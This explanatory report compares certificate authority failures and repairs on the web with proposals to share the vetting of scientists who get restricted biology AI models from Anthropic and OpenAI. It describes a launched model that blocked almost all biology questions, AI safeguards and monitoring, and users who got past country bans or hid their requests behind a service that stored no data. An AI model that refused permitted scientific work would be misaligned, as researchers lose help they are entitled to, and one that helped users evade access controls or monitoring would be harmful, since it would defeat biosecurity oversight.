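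When someone visits the bank's site, the browser checks the timestamps using the logs' public keys. It rejects any certificate without valid timestamps from at least two logs, even if the CA's signature is correct. Chrome began to require this for all new certificates in April 2018, and Apple followed later that year and Firefox in 2025. It is up to the bank to search the logs for its own name, or pay a monitoring service to do so, and complain if it finds a certificate it didn't order. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes CT as meant to detect mis-issuance, not directly prevent it.

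A log is built so that its operator cannot secretly delete or change an entry. The operator's software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until only one remains. The operator signs and publishes that last fingerprint, which would change if any entry did. To prove that a log of n entries contains a certain certificate, the operator needs to supply only about log₂(n) fingerprints, or about 30 for a billion entries. Anyone who kept an older signed fingerprint can check that the current log still contains everything the older one did.

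A browser loading a page normally checks only that log operators promised to publish the certificate, not that they did. An operator who colluded with a dishonest CA could sign the promise and leave the certificate out of the log. Chrome therefore requires signed promises from logs run by at least two different organisations.

Under these rules, DigiNotar's intruder could have submitted the false Google certificate to the logs, leaving a copy the intruder could not erase, or kept it out of the logs, in which case today's main browsers would have rejected it. But CT would not have stopped DigiNotar's server from signing the certificate, and someone would still have had to notice the log entry.

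### Stricter checks before a CA signs

Website owners can now publish a list of the CAs that may issue certificates for their address. They do this with a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, which sits among the address's other public records. For example, the owner of example.com could publish

example.com. CAA 0 issue "letsencrypt.org"

and every CA except Let's Encrypt would then have to refuse an order for that address. The CA/Browser Forum's rules have required CAs to look for such records since September 2017. If an owner publishes none, any CA may still issue.

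CAA records address the problem that any CA could issue a certificate for any site, but they work only if the CA checks and obeys them, because browsers do not check them. A record for google.com would probably have stopped the false order at Comodo, where the attacker used the normal ordering system and Comodo's software could have checked for the record. It would not have helped at DigiNotar, where the intruder controlled the servers that signed certificates.

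Another new rule protects the check that an applicant controls a web address. If the CA looks for a random value on the applicant's website, an attacker who can divert traffic between the CA and the site can supply that value. In February 2022 attackers obtained a certificate this way for a site belonging to Kakao, a South Korean company. The cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap loaded code from that site, and the attackers stole about $1.9 million from the exchange's users.

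CAs must now repeat the check from several distant places on the internet. Since September 2025 they have had to refuse the certificate if too many of the results disagree, and the minimum number of remote places rises to five in mid-December 2026. An attacker would have to divert traffic in several parts of the world at once. Repeating the check does not help if the attacker has changed the address records, because every place then gets the same false answer. The hijackers of three country-code domains could change those records in October 2026.

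### Shorter lifetimes and faster blocking

Shorter lifetimes make revocation less important, because a browser can read the expiry date in the certificate without contacting another server. A false certificate issued today can work for more than six months if nobody notices it, but under the 47-day limit due in 2029 it would expire within seven weeks.

The drawback is more frequent renewal. A site that needs two certificates a year under the present limit will need about eight, which is impractical for an operator with many sites to manage by hand. Websites will also depend more on their CA being available when a renewal is due.

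Browser makers can also block a bad certificate faster than they could in 2011, when Microsoft took until July to protect its Zune player from Comodo's false certificates. Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's weak keys on 17 October 2026, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days, according to the public notice about the keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) reports that Chrome blocked the keys themselves and not just individual certificates. This also blocked the copies Sectigo had signed, and users did not have to update or restart their browsers. Many other programs never download such block lists, so their users had to wait for a software update.

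### Incident reports with deadlines

DigiNotar kept its breach secret for almost six weeks. Today browser makers expect a CA to report its own failures on Mozilla's public bug tracker, with a preliminary report within 72 hours and a full one within two weeks. The full report must explain the cause, identify the affected certificates and give dates for the corrections. Anyone can then question the CA in the same thread.

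A CA has 24 hours to revoke a certificate in the most serious cases, such as a stolen private key or a failure to check who controlled the address, and five days in most others. A missed deadline doesn't lead to a fine, but it goes on the public record that browser makers consult when they decide whether to keep trusting the CA.

### How later failures came to light

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | What browser makers did |
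|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | A customer and outside researchers | Over a year before Mozilla learned of a false GitHub certificate | Rejected new certificates from October 2016 and the rest from 2017 |
| Entrust, 2024 | Participants in Mozilla's public discussions, and Entrust itself | Google described failures over six years | Rejected certificates issued after November 2024 |
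| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Google, from a series of incidents | About a year | Chrome rejected certificates issued after 31 July 2025 |
| Fina, 2025 | Outsiders who found its certificates in the logs | 18 months after the first certificate | Microsoft blocked the certificates; Chrome, Firefox and Apple had never trusted Fina by default |
| eMudhra, 2026 | An outside researcher | 18 months after the weak keys were made | All four blocked the keys within days; Chrome later rejected new certificates |

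WoSign, a Chinese CA, had issued a certificate for GitHub's main domain to a customer who controlled only a subdomain. It had also secretly bought StartCom, another CA, and backdated some certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. Mozilla and Google decided to reject certificates that either company issued from late October 2016 onward.

The false dates exposed a weakness in that approach. To reject only new certificates, a browser has to know when each one was issued, and in 2016 browsers relied on the date the CA wrote in the certificate. Mozilla's only deterrent was a threat to remove both companies completely if it caught them backdating again. Chrome now uses the earliest log timestamp instead, which the CA can't choose. This makes it much safer to accept existing certificates until they expire while rejecting everything issued later.

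Google and Mozilla also stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA with many large corporate customers. In March 2024 Entrust found that thousands of its certificates had a formatting fault. It kept issuing them for a time and did not revoke them by the deadline. Nobody could have used the fault to impersonate a website, but when Google announced its decision in June, it cited years of broken rules and unmet promises to improve. Cloudflare reported that Entrust turned to another CA, SSL.com, to supply its customers with certificates, much as Symantec had turned to DigiCert.

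Chrome next removed Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and Netlock, from Hungary. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* quotes Google's reason as "patterns of concerning behavior". Google announced the decision on 30 May 2025, two months before it took effect. Google (2025) told site owners that they could delay moving to a new CA by getting one more certificate from their old one before the cutoff, but would eventually have to move. It had also added a Chrome setting that let them test the effect in advance.

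Under its policy, Google asks whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Google doesn't have to show harm, so Symantec's defence that its certificates had done "no consumer harm" would count for little today. Browser makers still decide separately and at different times. According to CyberMaterial's *Chrome To Distrust Two More CA Certificates*, Apple stopped trusting one of Netlock's roots in November 2024, more than eight months before Chrome acted.

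*Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a practitioner's post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, responded to the announcement with "a weary nod of recognition". The weariness is understandable, because years of public reports had not stopped some CAs from repeating their mistakes. But removals alone are a poor measure of whether the reports work, because a CA that reads about another's failure and fixes the same fault rarely makes the news.

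With eMudhra, the public questions mattered more than the original fault. Chrome removed one of the company's roots but still trusted another. Google, other browser makers and members of the public asked how eMudhra generated and protected its keys. The company announced that it would leave the business, and EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reported its early estimate that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing. The Chrome Root Program, which manages Chrome's list, complained in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra had not shown the danger was limited to the known keys.

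Chrome therefore rejects certificates under the remaining root if their earliest log timestamp is later than 16 November 2026. Anyone who now discovers another weak eMudhra key cannot use it to make a certificate that Chrome will accept, because no honest log will backdate a timestamp. The last certificates issued before the cutoff can remain valid until early June 2027, whereas under the 47-day limit they would all have expired by early January.

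### Fina's certificates sat in the logs for 18 months

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that millions of devices rely on to translate web addresses into network locations. An attacker with one of the certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service, seen which sites a person looked up and sent back false locations. The attacker would also have needed to intercept the connection, and the person's software would have had to trust Fina.

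Fina told Cloudflare that it had entered the wrong numerical addresses while testing its systems. The certificates also contained domain names such as test11.hr, most of which nobody had registered, so Fina had evidently not checked who controlled them. Symantec's staff had made the same kind of test certificate a decade earlier.

Fina had put the certificates in the public logs, so anyone could have found the first one in February 2024. The earliest public report that Cloudflare lists is a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received a report through its bug-reporting programme the next day and another early on 3 September, but staff misjudged both. They began to act later that morning, after seeing a message on a public mailing list. Zhang sent the details to Mozilla's policy list and to Fina the same day, noting that three of the certificates were still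 valid (*Incident Report*, 2025).

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs CT logs and alerts customers when unexpected certificates appear for their websites. But its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It had also not filtered the alerts well enough, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand, so it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains. Other large organisations probably have the same difficulty, and shorter certificate lifetimes will make it worse, because several times as many legitimate certificates will be added to the logs.

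Fina also had chances to notice. Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina revoked nine of the 12 certificates before the first public report, including five within about half an hour of issuing them. On 6 November 2024 it revoked three in less than five minutes. Staff may have been cleaning up after tests or may have seen that the address was wrong, but Fina issued six more certificates for 1.1.1.1 after that day.

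The logs were very useful once Cloudflare started looking. Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 on 3 September and had a list of nine of the twelve unauthorised certificates 15 minutes later. It later found the other three, and a search for all its other names found no more. About nine hours after being notified, Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

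The discovery still depended partly on luck. Most software that makes encrypted connections to services like 1.1.1.1 does not require log timestamps, so Fina's certificates could have worked with that software without appearing in a log. Cloudflare urged the operators of root stores that include Fina to consider requiring all their CAs to log certificates. It also objected to Fina's explanation, which seemed to treat publishing the test certificates as part of the mistake. Publishing them was correct, and it was the only reason anyone found them.

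Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not have seen an attacker between a user and its service. It checked historical records for signs that someone had diverted its traffic and found none. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim.

The stricter checks before signing would not have prevented this. CAA records cover names, not numerical addresses, and repeating a check from several places doesn't help when staff skip the check. A 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes would have reduced the exposure, because the certificate issued on 24 May 2025 would have expired on 10 July. Fina's certificates were valid for a year, so it remained usable until Fina revoked it in September.

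### When a signature method breaks

These repairs assume that only the holder of a private key can sign with it. If someone finds a practical way to calculate a signature algorithm's private keys from its public ones, they can forge the signature of every CA that uses that algorithm, including the most careful. They don't need to break into a CA's systems, because its public keys are in its certificates. Having many competing CAs doesn't help if they all use the same algorithm.

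CT could fail at the same moment, because the logs generally sign their timestamps with ECDSA P-256, a method some CAs also use. An attacker who could break P-256 could forge both the certificate and the logs' timestamps, and the certificate would never appear in a log. At eMudhra only one company's keys were weak, so browser makers could solve the problem by blocking eight keys.

In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome plans to stop trusting all CA keys that use P-256, starting on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Site owners have a little over three months to replace these certificates, whereas Symantec's customers had almost nine months before the first deadline in the final plan. The ban applies to every affected CA, regardless of its record.

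Google did not explain the short deadline. A day earlier, the US agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had said in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, a British official quoted in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms.

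The evidence that P-256 is one of them is unofficial. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, which protects classified US systems, told the operators of those systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites widely use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda inferred from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which include P-256, may be open to an attack that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack on it is faster than expected but still too slow to use.

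US agencies advise moving sooner to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the move immediately, starting with an inventory of the cryptography they depend on. NIST (2026), which sets civilian standards, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and said it remained confident in its own post-quantum standards.

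The size of the new signatures is a practical drawback for websites. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature is 2,420, and a browser checks several for each connection. Google plans to support Merkle Tree Certificates, a format in which one signature can cover a large batch of certificates, and is working with CAs to make them available very early in 2027. Soghoian worries that organisations, having expected much longer to make such changes, will rush them and cause outages.

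*Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) distinguishes the signatures that identify a website from the key agreement that keeps its traffic secret. Attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it years later if they break the key agreement. But a forged signature is useful only while software still accepts the signature method, so browser makers can protect future visits by rejecting that method before attackers can forge signatures with it.

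Chrome's ban leaves a gap because it covers only the CAs' keys. Google strongly encourages site owners to replace their own P-256 keys but has not announced a deadline. An attacker who worked out a bank's private key could impersonate the bank using its genuine certificate, so the logs would contain no false certificate to find. Equipment outside the browser may be even harder to protect. The NSA warns that some devices check their built-in software with signature methods that nobody can change after purchase, so their owners may have to replace the hardware.

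## How are scientists vetted for restricted AI today, and who proposes sharing the check?

AI companies vet scientists separately. Anthropic, maker of Claude, and OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, each run a trusted access programme for the life sciences. As of early December 2026, neither has announced that it accepts the other's approvals, and nobody has announced a shared vetting body. Each company therefore decides which scientists to trust and acts on its own decision, which makes it both the issuer and the relying party.

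### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names. Any customer can use Fable, while Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Biologists need Mythos because Fable refuses most professional work in their field. Small AI systems called classifiers send requests on restricted topics to an Opus model, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, and about 85% fewer biology requests went to Opus. The change mainly helped doctors and people with questions about health or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

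Anthropic vets scientists because legitimate and harmful projects can look alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier given only the request may not be able to tell such a project from a poisoner's, so it helps to know who is asking. But relying on identity also makes a false approval valuable. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else.

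Anthropic vets life science professionals through its Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which it developed with the US government. In August 2026 it announced that it had enrolled the first participants. When it released Mythos 5.1 at the end of that month, only a set of US organisations could use the model, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad. By late November any life sciences researcher could apply for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic did not say there whether it now accepts organisations outside the United States.

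These announcements describe the participants as "vetted" but give no criteria, and they don't make clear whether a government agency approves each applicant or only helped to design the programme. An outsider therefore can't judge how hard it would be to get in under false pretences. Certificate authorities, by contrast, must follow published rules for checking applicants.

The government has had power over access as a whole. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations after the government lifted export controls. So a scientist can pass a company's vetting and still lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A shared vetting body could not prevent this, because its credential would only show that a scientist had passed the checks.

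Approved users get safeguards designed for professional life-science research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. A vetted virologist who also wanted help with restricted cybersecurity work would have to apply to a different programme. The LSVP also loosens the biology safeguards on some of Anthropic's less capable models.

Monitoring continues after approval. Under the rules in *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems search them for harmful content. Anthropic says this is because some kinds of misuse only show up across many requests. A drug company might hesitate to leave its unpublished research on another company's servers for a month, so Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's infrastructure. Automated monitoring will continue, but by default the customer's staff will do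 any human review.

That protects confidential research but somewhat weakens supervision. A research organisation might dismiss a warning about one of its own scientists, much as CrossCert's managers overrode Symantec's flags. Anthropic could reduce this risk by checking a sample of the dismissed warnings itself.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has several programmes with different entry requirements. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes one for selected institutions, and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers OpenAI's ordinary models. Its most capable biology models are a separate family, GPT-Rosalind, which has two levels of access, Discovery and Research. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how to apply for both levels, and the *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use for defensive projects.

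| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access | Selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI | More detailed answers on topics with both good and harmful uses |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose that fits their mission | Ordinary models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | An older Rosalind model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring than Research |
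| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after a more demanding review | Rosalind models for advanced biology; the newest only for a limited set of organisations |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | The head of a laboratory at a US university | GPT-Rosalind in OpenAI's own apps, but not for use in the laboratory's software |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Universities, non-profits, smaller companies and other qualified teams | Free use of GPT-Rosalind in software for defensive projects |

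To get access to GPT-Rosalind, a verified member of an organisation applies on its behalf and describes the research and intended use. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which level the organisation qualifies for. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account must then accept the terms before anyone can use the model.

The form for Trusted Access for Biology Research requires verifiable proof of each applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to act for their organisation. The organisation also declares which safeguards it has in place, including a way to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person who watches for insider threats.

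The form collects these declarations as tick boxes, which prove as little as the ones Comodo's partners ticked. OpenAI has some protection because it can ask for more documents at any time and treats a false statement as a serious breach of contract. But the threat of losing a contract is more likely to deter a real university than an impostor.

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. This deadline is stricter than the 72 hours browser makers give a CA for a preliminary report. However, CAs report publicly, while the organisation only has to tell OpenAI.

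OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", the same words Google uses for its power over Chrome's list of CAs. Under the special access programme, the models still block answers associated with weapons or other acute risks, even for approved users, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. GPT-Rosalind's approved users may use the model only for their organisation's internal research and may not share access with outsiders.

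### The administrator who adds the users

OpenAI approves the organisation, but the organisation's administrators invite people to the account and switch the model on for them. Much like an Enterprise RA, an administrator knows who works in which laboratory and can remove someone who leaves.

Administrators can also grant access by mistake. In some types of account, a user can have several roles, and one role can grant access to GPT-Rosalind even if another has it switched off. An administrator who forgets a user's old role could therefore leave that user with access nobody intended. OpenAI recommends switching the model off in the default role and reviewing all of a user's roles.

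OpenAI keeps approvals narrow, which limits the damage a mistaken one can do. One laboratory's approval does not extend to everyone with an email address at the same university. Approval for Discovery does not include Research, and approval to use a model in ChatGPT does not cover using it in the organisation's own software.

OpenAI approves a particular organisation to use a particular model for stated purposes, so even within one company, a scientist's approval does not carry over to every model or use. A shared credential could replace the repeated checks of identity and employment, but OpenAI would probably still want to decide for itself how much access each project needs. Sharing would therefore save some work, but less than if one shared check replaced five complete ones.

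Anthropic also has separate checks for different purposes. In August it opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists around the world. The head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution must be verified to qualify, and can then add the laboratory's researchers. Verification does not give access to restricted biology, and Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models for the time being. A virologist who heads a laboratory could therefore pass this check and still need to go through the LSVP to use Mythos.

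Suppose that virologist works at an American university and wants to compare Mythos with GPT-Rosalind. She applies to the LSVP and separately to OpenAI, through either its Academic Plan or her university's existing agreement. If she moves to a university in Kenya, the Academic Plan no longer covers her laboratory. Her new university would need its own agreement with OpenAI, even though her training and research have not changed.

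Because each company vets users separately, each also suspends them separately. If OpenAI ended a laboratory's access for misuse, its terms would not require it to warn Anthropic, and the laboratory could keep using Mythos until Anthropic noticed a problem itself. Anthropic could learn of the suspension from the registry of excluded users that Feldman and colleagues proposed, even if the companies never agreed on a shared credential.

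### Who would vouch for the scientists?

The main proposals differ over who should vouch for scientists. *Know Your Scientist*, by Feldman and colleagues, proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff. Each AI company would then trust statements from many institutions. Universities already employ people who oversee laboratory safety, so the scheme could start without a new organisation.

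An attacker could get in through the least careful institution on the list. Someone with a false credential from a small institute would reach the same model as a professor at a famous university. A government with a secret weapons programme might not need a false credential, since it could have a real institute vouch for real employees.

Besides vouching, Feldman and colleagues propose screening what the models produce and monitoring for behaviour that does not fit the stated research. These checks could catch someone whom a careless or dishonest institution had approved, as long as the AI company, not that institution, ran them.

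The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, published a framework for managed access in January 2026 to help developers of biological AI tools match access to the risk a tool poses. The developer still decides whom to admit, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Such guidance could make the companies' standards more alike, but it would not by itself spare a scientist from repeating the same check.

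*Know Your Researcher* comes closer to a shared vetting body. It proposes a portable credential that a scientist could take from one AI company to another. It is a hackathon project, a quick prototype, so it is evidence of interest in the idea but not evidence that the idea works in practice. The hardest choice also remains open, because the AI companies must still agree on whose signature to accept, and so on whether to rely on one issuer or many.

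### Exemption certificates for DNA orders

The most similar system in operation controls orders for DNA, not access to AI. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, offers these companies a free service that checks each order against a database of hazardous sequences. Companies should refuse orders that match, but SecureDNA created exemption certificates for laboratories with good reasons to work with such material.

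Authority passes down a chain of certificates, as it does on the web. SecureDNA controls the root key, which signs certificates for intermediate issuers. These issuers sign certificates for people such as a university's biosafety officer. The officer can then sign an exemption for a researcher, who sends it with an order, and SecureDNA's software checks every signature up to the root. The researcher must also prove they have a registered device, so a thief cannot use a copied certificate file without the device.

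An exemption lets its holder order only particular material and is not a general finding that the holder is trustworthy, so a researcher who studies one virus does not automatically get permission to order DNA from another.

An exemption ends when it expires or is added to a revocation list. The software checks every certificate in the chain, so revoking a biosafety officer's certificate also disables the exemptions signed with it. If someone stole an officer's signing key, SecureDNA could revoke that officer's certificate without affecting researchers at other universities. Browser makers could not single out Comodo's Italian partner in this way in 2011.

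SecureDNA's servers make this check when an order arrives, so the companies that make the DNA do not each have to fetch the latest list. That avoids the soft-fail problem that let browsers accept revoked certificates. It also makes the system depend heavily on SecureDNA, which controls the root key and runs the service that decides whether an exemption is valid. An officer's stolen key would affect one branch of the system, but a thief with the root key could create new issuers that looked genuine, and the DNA companies would have no list of their own to check them against.

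## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Certificate authority failures are a good guide to how a shared vetting body could fail, but the vetting body's job would be harder. Browsers rely on a signature that shows who approved an applicant but not how carefully, and AI companies would do the same. A certificate authority mostly checks a fact that software can test, while a vetting body would have to judge people. The vetting body's mistakes would also be harder to notice and undo.

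The comparison holds best for the causes of the three failures, none of which depended on anything peculiar to websites. DigiNotar lost track of what it had signed, Comodo trusted a partner whose account an attacker had taken over, and Symantec relied on audits that missed its partners' faults. Any organisation that signs statements for others to rely on could do the same. The repairs are a weaker precedent because they depended on two facts about websites that are not quite true of scientists' credentials. Public logs help because a site's owner knows which certificates it ordered, and revocation helps because a false certificate is useless once browsers reject it.

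### Weaknesses that both systems share

An AI company that accepts a shared credential gives up most of its ability to check the scientist. *Know Your Researcher Bio*, the hackathon prototype of a portable credential, is deliberately designed this way. A human reviewer makes one decision about the scientist. The AI company's software then checks the credential's signature, status and scope, and that the person presenting it is its holder, but it never receives the scientist's documents or the reviewer's notes. If the reviewer accepted a forged employment letter, every company would accept the resulting credential, and none would have the letter to examine.

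The body would also have to delegate, because it could not know who works in every laboratory. Feldman and colleagues point out that the United States already delegates decisions about access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which ones to control and checks whether the law bars a person from handling them. Each registered institution then decides who gets access among the people who pass. That is safer than Comodo's arrangement with its Italian partner, because an institution can't overrule the government's check.

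Feldman and colleagues would also let institutions sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars and independent researchers. This would help scientists without a university affiliation, but a thief who stole a sponsoring office's account could then use it to vouch for a stranger. That would remove the limit that makes a stolen university account less dangerous than a stolen Comodo partner account.

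Honest scientists can lose access through other people's misconduct, much as Symantec's customers had to replace their certificates. In April 2026, health data from UK Biobank, which holds information on more than 500,000 volunteers, appeared for sale online in China. The charity had made the data available to three research institutions. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the sale as a breach of the agreement with the researchers and their institutions, so the charity had vetted the recipients and had a contract with them. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported that the charity paused access to the database while it investigated. Most of the scientists who lost access had no connection with the three institutions.

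Issuers also have reasons to say little about their failures, and a vetting body would have a legitimate one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research but doesn't name the scientists, institutions or countries, because doing so could expose people to harm. A CA can usually publish a false certificate without hurting anyone, but publishing a doubtful approval might ruin an innocent scientist's career. A vetting body would therefore find it harder to write public incident reports like those on Mozilla's bug tracker, and it could cite confidentiality to hide its own carelessness.

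### The key stolen from Microsoft

Browsers accepted many CAs besides the three that failed. Microsoft is closer to a single issuer, because its own identity system signs the tokens that open its customers' mailboxes. A token is a statement that a user has logged in, and Microsoft's mail service accepts it much as a browser accepts a certificate. In May 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that US investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to forge these tokens.

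According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have opened almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, but Microsoft believes the group held back to reduce the chance of detection.

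Two mistakes gave one key this much reach. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys after the manual process led to a major outage that year. Microsoft had also intended the key only for consumer accounts, such as private Hotmail addresses. When it began listing consumer and business keys in one place, it did not properly update the software that told them apart, so its business mail service accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. An AI company's software could similarly accept a credential for everyday biology work as clearance for the company's most restricted model.

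The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. On 15 June its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day an alert they had written went off several times. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, and few if any other victims had that licence. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On 26 June it realised that the attackers' login tokens carried a genuine Microsoft signature but had not come from its identity system.

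DigiNotar's intruder had to use the company's servers to sign certificates, which left log entries and database records. Storm-0558 had Microsoft's signing key and signed tokens with its own software, so Microsoft had no record of issuing them. A thief with a vetting body's key could likewise forge credentials for scientists who don't appear in the body's records.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies record every token they issue and accept only tokens that match a record. Google had already rebuilt much of its system this way. But the Board noted that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's tokens, and AI companies that accepted a shared body's credentials would be in the same position.

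Microsoft's public statements were a separate failure. It investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence that a crash dump had contained the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For six months customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found the cause, when it still didn't know how the group had got in or whether it could get in the same way again.

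The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It wanted the company to publish a plan for reform and to consider delaying new features until security had improved. These remedies rest on the assumption that customers will stay, and with more than a billion of them, Microsoft would have been even harder to drop than Symantec. Because Microsoft ran both the identity system and the mail service, it could cancel the key and repair the mail software itself within weeks. A shared vetting body would not have that advantage, because every AI company would have to act if the body lost its key.

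### Fewer credentials and fewer companies

An AI company could probably overcome the Board's objection about outside services, because there would be few credentials to check. Let's Encrypt alone serves hundreds of millions of websites, while restricted biology models might have thousands of vetted users, or perhaps tens of thousands. A list of 10,000 serial numbers at 20 bytes each is only 200 kilobytes, so the vetting body could send every company the complete list of valid credentials every few minutes, signed with a separate key. A thief who stole only the key for signing credentials could forge one, but companies would reject it because its number would not be on the list.

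A list of accepted credentials would be stricter than a revocation list, because companies would reject any credential not on it, even if nobody had reported that credential as false. Companies would not have to contact the body each time a scientist logged in, so the body would not learn when each scientist was working.

AI companies could also avoid soft-fail by refusing access when the latest list did not arrive. With only a few thousand scientists affected, losing a few hours would be tolerable if outages were rare.

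The other big advantage is that an AI company sees what its users ask for, while a browser learns almost nothing about what a certificate's holder intends to do with it. Feldman and colleagues give the example of two users whose designs resemble parts of a virus. One has declared that she is developing an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer can confirm that the designs fit her project and let her continue. The other said he was studying mitochondrial genomes, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate. The State Department caught Storm-0558 in much the same way, by noticing odd behaviour from users whose credentials looked valid.

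Monitoring works only if someone keeps the records and has time to read them. In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform that served dozens of life scientists hid their requests behind a service that stored no data. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose tamper-evident records of how each biological design was made. They consider the technology mature and worry more that nobody has organised a body to run the system and that institutions lack the staff to review the records. Cloudflare had a similar problem with its certificate alerts. Even with enough staff, it would be hard to catch a genuine scientist who misused a model slowly and carefully, as Feldman and colleagues concede.

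### Judging a scientist's intent

Software can usually confirm in seconds whether an applicant controls a web address, but a reviewer may be unable to confirm whether a scientist's work is legitimate. Anthropic's five cases show this difficulty.

| Research | Possible benefit | Reason for concern | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | Planned at a military institute, and aimed to make the virus more harmful | Blocked the original grant application |
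| Avian influenza | Early warning of dangerous natural strains | Could help someone create a pandemic strain | Confined the work to the weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Understanding how to weaken a virus | The same knowledge could help to strengthen one | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | The method could also produce paralysing toxins | Mostly did not block it |
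| Redesigned toxins | Medical treatments | The scientist wanted the substances described vaguely in progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It still banned the accounts it found because the users had evaded its ban on access from their countries. That evasion also makes them an unusual group, so the cases provide little evidence of how often a properly vetted scientist would misuse a model.

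Well-informed readers drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya project: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. Anthropic's investigators could read what the users had asked for, whereas a vetting body would usually have only an application and some references.

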